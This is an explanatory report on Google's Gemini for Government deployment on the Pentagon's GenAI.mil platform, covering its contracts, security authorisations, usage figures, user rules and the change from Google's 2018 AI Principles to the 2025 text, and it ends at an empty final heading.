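# Gemini for Government on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil Platform, and Google's AI Principles

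## What Google and the Pentagon announced in December 2025

GenAI.mil is a website that gives US Department of Defense staff access to commercial generative AI models. The department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, opened the site on 9 December 2025. The first product on the site was Gemini for Government, a package that Google Cloud sells to public agencies. It combines Google's Gemini models with search across an organisation's own files and with tools for building agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps.

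Google presented the deployment as a tool for unclassified work. Ten months earlier, the company had removed a 2018 list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, from its AI Principles, its public statement of how it develops and supplies AI. In April 2026, it reportedly agreed to classified work as well, for "any lawful government purpose". Google's military business has therefore been limited at different times by the classification of the information, a ban on certain applications, and the law.

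### The platform and the contracts behind it

The War Department (2025) credited GenAI.mil to its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in the research and engineering office under Emil Michael, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Google Cloud (2025) said the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had selected Gemini. By May 2026, CDAO head Cameron Stanley was listing the platform among his office's projects, in testimony to Congress (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*).

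The intended users are about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Users need a common access card (the department's smart identity card) and a connection to its nonclassified network to log in, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), an article from the Pentagon's news service. A green banner at the top of the page reminds users what they may share on the site.

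In July 2025, Google won a contract with the CDAO worth up to $200 million, according to the company's announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025). The department could end up spending far less than that ceiling. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each received a parallel award with the same ceiling. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* describes the December launch as building on those four contracts. Neither Google nor the Pentagon mentioned the July contract in its December release, and neither gave a price for the deployment.

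Michael unveiled the platform at a conference on the day it opened. He said that models from other companies would follow, and he spoke of taking the technology beyond the unclassified network to "higher classification levels", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025).

### What the security authorisations certify

Both announcements use several security terms. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is sensitive government information that is not classified but still needs protection, such as personnel records or contract bids. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets common security requirements for the cloud services that federal agencies buy. FedRAMP High, its strictest tier, is for unclassified data whose loss or corruption could do severe harm.

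The Pentagon has its own scale, the Impact Levels. Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the highest authorisation for systems that store and process sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Gemini for Government runs on GenAI.mil at IL5. Google already had authorisations for classified data when it won the July contract, but these covered a separate product that runs on hardware cut off from outside networks.

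This kind of authorisation covers data protection. Assessors look at how a service encrypts and separates stored data, who can access it, and how the operator detects intrusions. They do not test whether a model summarises a regulation correctly or whether anyone should rely on it for a risk assessment. The Pentagon described the tools as certified for CUI and IL5, "making them secure for operational use". The certification supports the word "secure", but a reader could easily take "for operational use" as a judgement on how well the tools work, which the certification does not cover.

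Google also promised that the department's data on the platform "is never used to train Google's public models". That answers one of the worries service members raised in the first week, whether commercial models would learn from their prompts. They also wanted to know where their queries went and who could read them. Neither release covers those questions or how long the system keeps a prompt. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company builds AI systems for the military, pointed out that people tend to paste in too much context, including planning details and internal emails, to get a better answer.

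### Retrieval, and the dispute over Google Search

The Pentagon also made a claim about accuracy that needs some explanation. A language model on its own answers from patterns learned in training. Where those patterns are sparse, it often produces plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system uses the user's question to search a collection of documents, then gives the model the question along with the passages that match best. The model generates its answer from this combined text, and the system can attach citations to the passages.

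The collection may be a folder of regulations that the user has uploaded, or the web. With grounding in Google Search, the passages come from web pages that Google has indexed. GenAI.mil has both functions, and CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists them separately.

The War Department wrote in its release that Gemini for Government is "web-grounded against Google Search to ensure outputs are reliable", and that this dramatically reduces the risk of hallucination. Google did not mention grounding in its own release of the same day, although later press coverage attributed part of the Pentagon's sentence to the company.

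Nine days after the launch, an anonymous defence official took nearly the opposite view in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025). The official said that Google's product draws by default on what appears to be a store of cached web pages, and places citation markers next to the material it uses. Google probably curates the store, the official said, but the arrangement was "still catastrophic for accuracy in any context". The military's earlier chatbots retrieved from datasets that users had assembled for their own purposes, so people knew what was in them. Users of GenAI.mil can switch the web sources off, but the official doubted that the average user would know to look for the setting or understand why it mattered.

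A Google representative replied that GenAI.mil uses "multimodal RAG", retrieval that handles images and other media as well as text, and linked to a document on how the index is curated. The representative did not answer the reporters' specific questions.

Neither the Pentagon nor its critic offered a measurement. "Ensure" is too strong a word for retrieval, since a wrong web page can produce a wrong answer with a citation. But "in any context" also goes too far, because it includes drafting a job description, where a stray web source does little damage. Switching the web off doesn't give the user a vetted source either, because the model still relies on training data that no user can inspect, much of which probably came from the web too. The official's point about the default is stronger. Someone checking a regulation needs its text, and the people least likely to find the setting were those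 with the least experience of such tools. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* noted that six months later the Pentagon had still disclosed no error rates or accuracy metrics.

### The rollout

The platform went from launch order to debut in 54 days, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. Many employees had no warning. On 9 December, a pop-up with the line "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on their screens. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Others suspected a cybersecurity test, Lopez reported.

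Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent a memorandum to the whole department the same day (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). He expected every member to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", and wanted AI in their "battle rhythm every single day".

Training was the main complaint. The Pentagon's release had promised free training for all employees, and by 10 December its news service was linking to an online course. Yet a week later, people inside the department told DefenseScoop that they had seen no comprehensive guide or formal training, only a ban on uploading personal data. Both accounts may be accurate, since a link to a course is not the same as instructions for a particular job. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the tool until such instructions came. In May 2026 Stanley reported more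 than 30,000 people trained and over 1.2 million users, or about one in forty. A month later 50,000 had signed up for training and there was a waiting list, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).

Opinions of the product varied widely. A senior Army official called Gemini one of the better models the department had supplied, if not the best. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures for his company and found it covered points he had missed, though he warned colleagues to check everything. A reservist got usable 60-day training plans from it, but they lacked the military's doctrinal terms. A defence official said people were "furious" that it could do less than NIPRGPT, an older military chatbot that the Air Force was retiring.

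### How many people use it

Published adoption figures mix different counts. Unique users are all the people who have ever used the site, so that total can only rise. Daily and weekly users are the people active in a given day or week.

Most accounts open with a figure of 80,000 users. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported that James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, on models built in-house, when the second Trump administration came in. Michael gave the same figure for December 2025. In both cases it is a baseline for the department before GenAI.mil, though The Next Web and others took it for the platform's own users at launch.

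Unique users passed one million within two months. On 12 June 2026 Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", and some outlets reported 1.5 million daily users. He was almost certainly quoting the cumulative total. Eleven days later the CDAO (2026) said that 1.6 million people "have used" the platform. Hegseth's figures that month, as reported by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, were 1.3 million unique users and 77 million prompts. That is about 59 prompts per person over half a year, which also suggests that the 1.5 million were not daily users. The unique total had passed 1.7 million by the end of August, according to Jamison (2026) in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. In September Mazol said that half a million people used the platform nearly every day.

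The latest figure comes from Graham (2026), who reported on 24 September, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, that the platform had more than 2 million weekly users. Two days earlier, Mazol had given a total of 1.7 million people. The weekly count cannot exceed the total if both figures count people in the same way. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since Kelley (2026) had reported nearly the same number at the start of July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

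| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | about 80,000 | people in the department using any generative AI | Harper |
| 2 February 2026 | 1.1 million | unique users since launch | DefenseScoop |
| 14 May 2026 | over 1.2 million | users, apparently since launch | Stanley |
| 23 June 2026 | over 1.6 million | people who have ever used it | CDAO |
| 31 August 2026 | over 1.7 million | unique users since launch | Jamison |
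| 22 September 2026 | about 500,000 | people using it nearly every day | Harper |
| 24 September 2026 (reported) | more than 2 million | users in one week | Graham |

### ChatGPT and Grok join the platform

Gemini was the only AI model on the site for almost nine months. In February 2026, the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced a partnership to add ChatGPT. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that OpenAI later gave early July as the date. ChatGPT became available on 31 August 2026 as ChatGPT Mil, together with Grok for Government, a version of xAI's model that the Pentagon lists as Starshield AI. Both hold the same IL5 authorisation as Gemini, and the department offers free training for each.

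GenAI.mil does not offer Anthropic's Claude, although the site's menu listed it as coming soon in December. Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused them and designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, a federal district judge ruled against the designation in late August, but Michael maintained in September that a second designation, under a different law, still stood while an appeals court considered it.

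In late September the platform offered Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, all on the unclassified network. Mazol said at the time that the department would also put frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) on its secret and top-secret networks.

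## What "unclassified work" allows and what it leaves open

In its December release, Google Cloud (2025) wrote that department personnel "can use Gemini for Government for unclassified work". Its examples were simplifying personnel onboarding, automating redundant administrative tasks and speeding up contracting. Earlier in the release, it listed summarising policy handbooks, generating compliance checklists for particular projects, extracting key terms from statements of work (which specify what a contractor must deliver), and "creating detailed risk assessments for operational planning". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, described the product as "the same advanced AI that businesses use every day" for administrative efficiency and productivity.

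### Examples, permissions and prohibitions

An example shows one use of a product, a permission allows a use, and a prohibition rules one out even if a permission would otherwise cover it. Press coverage has tended to confuse the three. 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'* summed up Hegseth's list of tasks as "Office work, basically". That was a fair guess about how most people would use the site, but a list of office tasks doesn't prohibit other uses.

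Google introduced both of its lists with the words "Examples include", so neither is complete. The phrase "for unclassified work" grants permission and implies the release's only limit, that classified information stays off the system. The release names no forbidden purpose and doesn't mention weapons, targeting or surveillance.

Google also wrote that the product supports "unclassified business processes", which is good evidence of how it expected people to use the product but weak evidence of a second boundary. Few people would call choosing a target a business process, so the phrase could be read as a limit. But in the same release, Google offers help with operational planning, which in a military organisation means arranging forces, time and supplies for a mission, and gives "improving real-time decision-making" as a goal.

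Google used the same formula three months later. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) introduced Agent Designer, which lets users build agents by describing them in ordinary language. Personnel could use it "to support unclassified work tasks". The examples were drafting notes to read before a meeting, listing action items from a team call, writing award submissions, and breaking a large goal into a checklist with a timeline. The checklist example could apply to almost any goal, including moving an office or an artillery battery, and Google's wording permits both if the details are unclassified.

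Users had built more than 100,000 agents by late April, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov that the department supplies the tools but doesn't prescribe how people use them.

Most of the publicly known uses are clerical. In the first week, people told DefenseScoop about award packages, emails, memorandums, performance reviews and order writing. Kliger's team told Nextgov that someone at Navy Recruiting Command built a personnel database in three months instead of several years, and that a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the drafting of statements of work "from weeks to hours". In June, officials spoke of using the platform to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

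These accounts probably reflect ordinary use, though the Pentagon chose several of them and had no reason to choose an awkward one. Writing orders is the least clerical of these uses, since a military order can direct a training day or an attack. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Pentagon task force has also been streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Both are combat formations, but they also handle routine paperwork such as leave requests, so we can't tell from the units alone what the tool does for them.

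### The Pentagon's account of the same product

The War Department promised an era in which "every warfighter wields frontier AI as a force multiplier", meaning something that makes a force more effective without adding people. In a video released the same day, Hegseth said the department would keep fielding technology "to make our fighting force more lethal than ever before", 404 Media reported. He said the models could format documents, conduct research and "analyze video or imagery at unprecedented speed". Michael told his conference audience that the department was launching the platform for "three primary use cases", which DefenseScoop identified as organisational, intelligence and warfighting activities.

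Even when limited to unclassified work, the platform arguably serves warfighting from the first day. Much of the work behind a military operation is unclassified, including maintenance schedules, training plans and research in public sources. A battalion that finishes this work in half the time has more hours for training or fighting, even if no one ever asks the model about a target.

Other evidence suggests a more modest start. Hegseth's message to staff, quoted by Lopez, described a tool to "write documents, ask questions, conduct deep research, format content". Since Michael was already looking ahead to classified networks, his intelligence and warfighting categories may have described the department's plans as much as what it launched that day.

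The two accounts are compatible because Google mostly described tasks, while the Pentagon described what the tasks are for. A contracting officer can use the model to extract key terms from a statement of work for office chairs or for missiles, and the task is the same. Google's description of the tasks therefore shouldn't be treated as an assurance about their purpose.

### Testing the boundary on cases

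US officials classify information when its disclosure could damage national security. The boundary between classified and unclassified work therefore depends on what a user types or uploads and on what the answer contains. This boundary works better for some requests than for others.

Whether a user may draft an award citation on GenAI.mil depends almost entirely on classification. A citation for good service in a supply office is unclassified, so it is allowed, but one that describes a secret mission must be written elsewhere. In January 2026 the Marine Corps and the Navy both barred personally identifiable information from the platform, which caused trouble even for unclassified citations because they need a name and a rank. By late November the authorisation covered 36 categories of such information, according to Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guidance page for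 Marines that lists award citations among the common uses.

Before live firing at a rifle range, a unit fills in a worksheet of hazards and precautions, which is close to Google's own example of a risk assessment. The worksheet is normally unclassified, so the unit can use Gemini to fill it in, but being unclassified doesn't affect the danger that the model leaves out a hazard and nobody notices. Service members raised this case with DefenseScoop and asked who would be to blame for an injury.

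A request to analyze wind and cloud for a drone flight over a training area is unclassified, and the forecasts are public. The model would do the same analysis whether the drone carried a camera or a bomb. The time and place of a real strike would usually be classified, which would keep a full request off the platform. But a user could leave those details out and ask only what wind speed a certain aircraft can tolerate, and the unclassified limit would allow that question whatever the flight was for.

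Lopez reported that when someone asked the tool how it would help the department, its reply included processing and analysing satellite images. That is weak evidence of what it could do, because language models often describe their own abilities wrongly. In January the Marine Corps listed only PDF, Word and plain-text files as uploads. But the Navy's description, as summarised in *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026), includes image formats, and Hegseth had promised imagery analysis at the launch.

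If the function works as described, classification does less here than in the other cases to determine what the platform can be used for. Pictures from US spy satellites are generally classified, but pictures that the government buys from commercial operators often are not. An analyst could use a commercial picture to check a base for storm damage or to count vehicles at a foreign airfield. Counting the vehicles is intelligence work and could lead to a strike. Classification would keep that task off the platform only if the picture, the question or the resulting analysis were classified.

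**The boat-strike screenshot.** Soon after the launch, an anonymous Reddit user posted a screenshot of what appeared to be an exchange with the tool. Wilkins quoted the text in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal*. In it, the user posed as a commander who had ordered a missile strike on a suspected drug boat, then a second strike to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The scenario followed a recent US attack. The answer in the screenshot called the second order "unambiguously illegal" and said a service member would have to disobey it.

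The evidence for the exchange is thin. According to Wilkins, a military source for Straight Arrow News, a US news site, got a similar answer. The New Republic's *Pete Hegseth’s Own AI Bot Backfires on His Boat Strikes* reported that the source had pointed reporters to the Reddit thread, which would make the confirmation less independent. The screenshot doesn't show whether earlier prompts shaped the answer, and the same question can produce different answers on different days.

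If it is genuine, the restriction to unclassified work allowed the question, because the scenario contained no classified facts. The restriction would also have allowed a request to draft a legal defence of the second strike. In either case, the model's answer has no legal authority, and a commander who relied on it would still need a lawyer.

### The rules that bind users

Some rules beyond the press release apply. The platform has a section on policies and terms of use, which a reservist described to DefenseScoop, but those terms are unpublished. The military services have been more open. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message to all Marines, approved the platform for CUI and barred personal data, protected health information and classified material, but it did not ban any purpose. It told users to verify any output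 before using it officially and made them "accountable for any products derived from the system". That answers part of the question about the rifle range, at least for the Marine Corps, because it makes the person who used the tool responsible.

Edwards reported that a Navy memorandum of 28 January ordered all Navy organisations to move to the platform by 30 April and restricted the same kinds of data.

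The later loosening shows how a rule about data differs from a rule about purposes. The 36 categories the Semper Admin Portal now lists include names, ranks, biometrics, religious preference, law enforcement information and Social Security numbers. The page tells Marines to submit only the personal data a task needs, but it doesn't say which tasks justify using biometrics. Health records and classified material remain off limits, and a Marine who submits either faces administrative or disciplinary action.

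USAi, a platform that offers AI models to federal agencies, has a "Prohibited Uses" section in its *Rules of behavior*. GenAI.mil's public rules have no equivalent, though its unpublished terms may.

Military law applies whatever the product terms say. Tully Legal's *Generative AI at the DoW* points out that the Uniform Code of Military Justice has no article on AI and doesn't need one. A service member who breaks a lawful order about the tool, or knowingly signs a false report that it drafted, can already face charges. Tully Legal is a law firm that defends clients in such cases, so it has an interest in stressing the risk, but its basic point is sound. Law also limits what a commander may do with an analysis, including an unclassified one.

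### Google's product terms

Google has general terms that restrict what customers do with its products. It is much harder to establish whether they bind the Pentagon here.

The Google Cloud Acceptable Use Policy is the broadest. The version last modified on 13 October, two months before the launch, bars customers from using the services for "illegal activity", including terrorism and violence that can cause death or injury (Google, 2025). Because the policy lists violence as a kind of illegal activity, a military customer could argue that the ban does not cover lawful force. The policy also bars "invasive" purposes without defining the word. It has no clause on military use or weapons.

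Google's later version of the policy explicitly covers AI agents. Its weapons clause applies only to the company's mapping services, and only where using the weapon would probably break the law.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) goes further, barring content that facilitates "violence or the incitement of violence", with no exception for lawful violence, and content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". Read literally, this would exclude much ordinary military and intelligence work. But Google reserves the right to make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms, and it could easily count national defence as such a benefit.

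The policy covers only products "that refer to this policy". Google Cloud's documentation page *Abuse monitoring* (2025) describes automated checks of generative AI customers against both policies, which suggests that both normally apply to cloud customers. The page doesn't establish that Google runs those checks on GenAI.mil, or that the Pentagon accepted either policy unchanged.

Google's master agreement for the US public sector contains the clearest ban on a military purpose. It is a standard contract that names the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. Customers may not use the services for "High Risk Activities", defined as those where the use or failure of the services would reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or severe damage, "such as the creation or operation of weaponry". Google may suspend a customer immediately for a breach. Google's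 agreement for sales through resellers has the same definition.

This prohibition also covers unclassified work, so it would rule out using Gemini to help operate a weapon even if every file involved were public. It might also rule out the rifle-range assessment if a unit used the output without checking it, although Google advertises a very similar use. It would still allow the award citation.

No public document shows that the clause governs GenAI.mil. The form mentions Department of Defense agencies in a provision on software rights, so Google had such customers in mind. But an individual order takes precedence over the general terms, so a negotiated order could remove the clause.

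The same clause also bars material subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for weapons and military technical data. Such data is a standard category of CUI, and the published rules for GenAI.mil allow CUI without excluding that category. Google therefore probably waived or changed the restriction in the Pentagon's contract. It may have done the same with the ban on weaponry, but the contract is unpublished.

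## Google's 2018 pledges and the text that replaced them

From June 2018 to February 2025, Google's AI Principles included a public list of applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google dropped the list ten months before GenAI.mil opened, but the timing alone does not show that the removal made the deployment possible.

### Project Maven and the staff protest

In September 2017 Google took on a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. The work became public in March 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that by mid-April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel the contract, although Google insisted the work was for "non-offensive" purposes. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that dozens resigned in May.

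Under this pressure, Google decided not to renew the contract. Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June, and the same day Google Cloud's chief executive confirmed that the company would honour the existing contract but would not seek another (Greene, 2018, *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*). She called the work "low-res object identification using AI" and said its overarching intent was to save lives. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, insisted a year later that Maven "was not a weapons project", according to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019). He thought Google and the military had lost control of the story partly because the company told its employees too little.

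The 2018 text banned a little more than weapons. A ban on weapons alone would not have covered software that finds vehicles in drone footage, which can help someone decide where to fire but doesn't fire anything itself.

### The two texts side by side

In 2018 Google set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, followed by a list titled "AI applications we will not pursue". The February 2025 version of Google's *AI Principles* instead has three headings, on bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It has no list of excluded applications, so the right-hand column below gives the nearest wording.

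| Subject | What Google said in 2018 it would "not design or deploy" | Nearest wording in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Any technology that does "overall harm" or probably will. If the risk is material, Google goes ahead only if it believes the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | Google develops and deploys AI "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
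| Weapons | Weapons, and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | No mention of weapons. Google promises "safeguards to mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
| Surveillance | "Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | No mention of surveillance. Google promises "promoting privacy and security" |
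| International law and human rights | "Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

Qualifiers made the 2018 pledges narrower than they sound in summary. Kelleher pointed out that it was unclear which weapons have injury as their "principal purpose". A system that shoots down drones is a weapon by most definitions, but its makers could say its principal purpose is to destroy machines rather than injure people.

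The surveillance pledge had a similar weakness, because it ruled out only surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms". Peter Asaro, an academic who organised a letter against Maven, objected in 2018 that countries dispute those norms for espionage, cyberoperations and drones (Stanford CIS, *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*). Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) described the pledge more broadly, as covering any AI whose primary purpose is surveillance.

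Google's 2018 pledge on international law applied to a technology's purpose, so a tool built for a lawful purpose passed even if a customer later misused it. The 2025 wording is wider because Google promises oversight throughout development and deployment, which could catch that misuse. It is also looser because Google lists "user goals" alongside international law as aims of that oversight, and doesn't explain what it would do if the two conflicted.

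### From a ban to a weighing

If a defence ministry asked Google for software to guide a missile, the 2018 weapons pledge would require Google to refuse, whatever the benefits. Under the 2025 text, Google would instead have to consider whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The ministry might argue that a more accurate missile kills fewer bystanders, and Google's reviewers could accept that.

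A ban is also easier for outsiders to check than a weighing of benefits against risks. Anyone who learned of the missile contract in 2019 could have compared it with the pledge and called it a breach. Outsiders can't check a weighing this way, because Google doesn't publish how much weight it gives each benefit and risk.

In 2018 Google had already promised to proceed where "overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks", and even its pledge on overall harm allowed risky work if the benefits were large enough. The 2018 text combined this weighing of benefits against risks with a few outright refusals, and the 2025 revision kept only the weighing. Google had left room for such a change by ending the PDF edition of its 2018 *AI Principles* with a warning that the list of excluded applications "may evolve".

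In its 2018 principles, Google also said it would consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing custom solutions. In February 2025 it made a similar promise, to consider whether a project needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on widely available technology, but this appears in the blog post accompanying the revised principles and not in the principles themselves.

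Google didn't say which way this factor counts. Presumably a general-purpose product raises less concern, because the customer could buy something similar elsewhere and Google hasn't designed it for a harmful task. Pichai described Gemini for Government as the same AI that businesses use, which puts GenAI.mil in the general-purpose category.

### Google's reasons and its critics

James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the revision on 4 February 2025 in Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, as pervasive as mobile phones. They cited common standards from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies. They also argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and wanted like-minded companies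 and governments to build AI that "supports national security".

The point about general-purpose technology is partly persuasive, because a company that sells one model to millions of customers can't foresee every use, as Greene had admitted in 2018. But the 2018 text already allowed for technologies with many uses, and a company that sells a general model can still decline to build a weapon. Common standards are a weaker reason, because the framework Manyika and Hassabis cited, from the US standards agency NIST, helps organisations find and manage risks but doesn't list applications to refuse.

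National security is the reason most relevant to weapons. Someone who thinks democratic armed forces should have the best AI will see a blanket refusal to work on weapons as an obstacle. National security less clearly required Google to drop the surveillance pledge, which ruled out only surveillance that violates accepted norms. Manyika and Hassabis themselves named respect for human rights as a value that should guide AI.

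Their post did not mention that the list had been removed. When AFP asked about the removal, a Google spokesperson referred the news agency to the same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In a letter from Senator Markey's office (2025), three senators then asked Pichai why Google had removed the list and whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before doing anything that conflicted with the 2018 text.

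In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC objected that the new language was vague enough to allow military weapons and surveillance, and urged Google to honour its earlier commitments. In *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". It doubted that current models could distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive harm to civilians, as humanitarian law requires. It wanted Google to justify the change and describe its safeguards in detail.

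*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quotes Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, as saying that Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people".

EPIC was right about what the text allows. "Almost meaningless" is a little harsh, since Manyika and Hassabis also wrote that Google's research and applications would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights. The centre's request for detail is harder to answer. To the extent that Google replied, it did so in the post itself, where it promised case-by-case assessment and noted that its product policies still prohibit things such as illegal use. The text alone can't show whether Mitchell's prediction about what Google would choose to do was right.

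### Would the old text have barred GenAI.mil?

Anyone claiming that Google had to drop the pledges before it could supply GenAI.mil would need to show that the 2018 text barred such work and that Google would have obeyed it.

The 2018 pledges give little support for a ban on office work. In the same post, Pichai promised to keep working with governments and the military "in many other areas". He named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. His list began with "These include", so other work could qualify. Greene added "productivity tools", which is close to how Google described its product in December 2025. An assistant that drafts memorandums and summarises handbooks doesn't have injury as its principal purpose, even if its users are soldiers.

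The word "implementation" is a better basis for arguing that the 2018 pledges would have barred Gemini's use on GenAI.mil. Google had ruled out technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury, so a customer's use might put an otherwise innocent product off limits. Google's examples of uses for GenAI.mil included risk assessments for operational planning. If officers used Gemini to plan a raid, a critic could say that it facilitated injury.

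The word "directly" narrows that argument, though. A list of road hazards for a convoy is several decisions away from any shot, while a ranked list of targets is much closer. "Principal" also seems to modify both "purpose" and "implementation". If so, a few planners among more than a million users wouldn't put the whole platform off limits.

The result could be different for a single agent. If a unit used Agent Designer to build one that ranks targets from commercial satellite pictures, injury would arguably be that agent's main purpose. But Google had promised only not to "design or deploy" such technology itself, and in this case the unit would design the agent with Google's tools. For technologies with several uses, Google had promised only to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications".

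Google at first interpreted its principles more strictly than their wording required. In *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons*, a representative told The Verge that the company would probably not have joined Maven if the principles had existed earlier. The Verge noted that the text seemed to permit "non-offensive" work of that kind, but the representative considered it too close for comfort. By that standard, the video and imagery analysis that Hegseth advertised for GenAI.mil would have been doubtful too. However, Google had developed technology for the military under Maven, whereas GenAI.mil users upload files to a product that Google sells widely.

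### Google's defence contracts, 2018 to 2025

In October 2018, while the pledges were in force, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it wasn't sure the work would fit the AI Principles. It also disliked the plan to choose a single winner, according to *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018).

A year later Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told a conference that he found the company's reputation for avoiding national security work "frustrating". Defense One reported that Google's work with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center covered cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation. Google was also working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and seeking certifications to handle classified data. Walker ruled out work on weapons. In 2020 the Defense Innovation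 Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, selected Google for a cloud security project, GovCon Wire reported.

The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which it planned to split among several companies. Google wanted to take part. Almost 1,000 employees voted for a question to management that quoted the AI Principles and asked "What changed?", according to NBC DFW's *Google's Pursuit of Military Cloud Deal Was Among Top Issues*. Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene at Google Cloud, replied that many areas of work would present "no conflict to Google's AI principles". He said that with several suppliers, no company would have to do everything. In a blog post quoted by GovCon Wire, he listed personnel records, medical records and recruitment analysis as possible uses.

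The distinction is reasonable because a sole supplier has less freedom to turn down individual tasks. It also allowed Google to join the next Pentagon cloud contract under the same pledges that had helped keep it out of the previous one. In December 2022 Google became one of four JWCC suppliers, with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The contracts covered unclassified, secret and top-secret work, according to Lopez (2022) in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*. PBS put their combined value at $9 billion in *Pentagon splits $9 billion cloud computer network contract between 4 firms* (2022).

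The closest precedent for GenAI.mil is Google Workspace, the company's email, documents and other office software. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) tried it with some of its scientists and engineers. In October 2022 the Army began supplying it to up to 250,000 people and authorised it for controlled unclassified information, C4ISRNET (2022) reported. The Army closed the accounts on 28 February 2025, weeks after Google dropped its pledges, but for an unrelated reason. Fewer than 16 per cent of the intended military users had taken it up, according to *Army to sunset Army Google Workspace accounts* (Austin, 2025).

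The Army's Workspace contract shows that Google was willing to supply office tools to a large military workforce under the old pledges. It is an imperfect precedent because the Army was mainly buying email and collaboration software, while the pledges concerned AI. The business automation for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center is a closer precedent, though Walker gave few details. Together, these contracts make it hard to argue that Google understood the 2018 text as a ban on administrative AI for the Pentagon.

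### Would Google have kept to the pledges?

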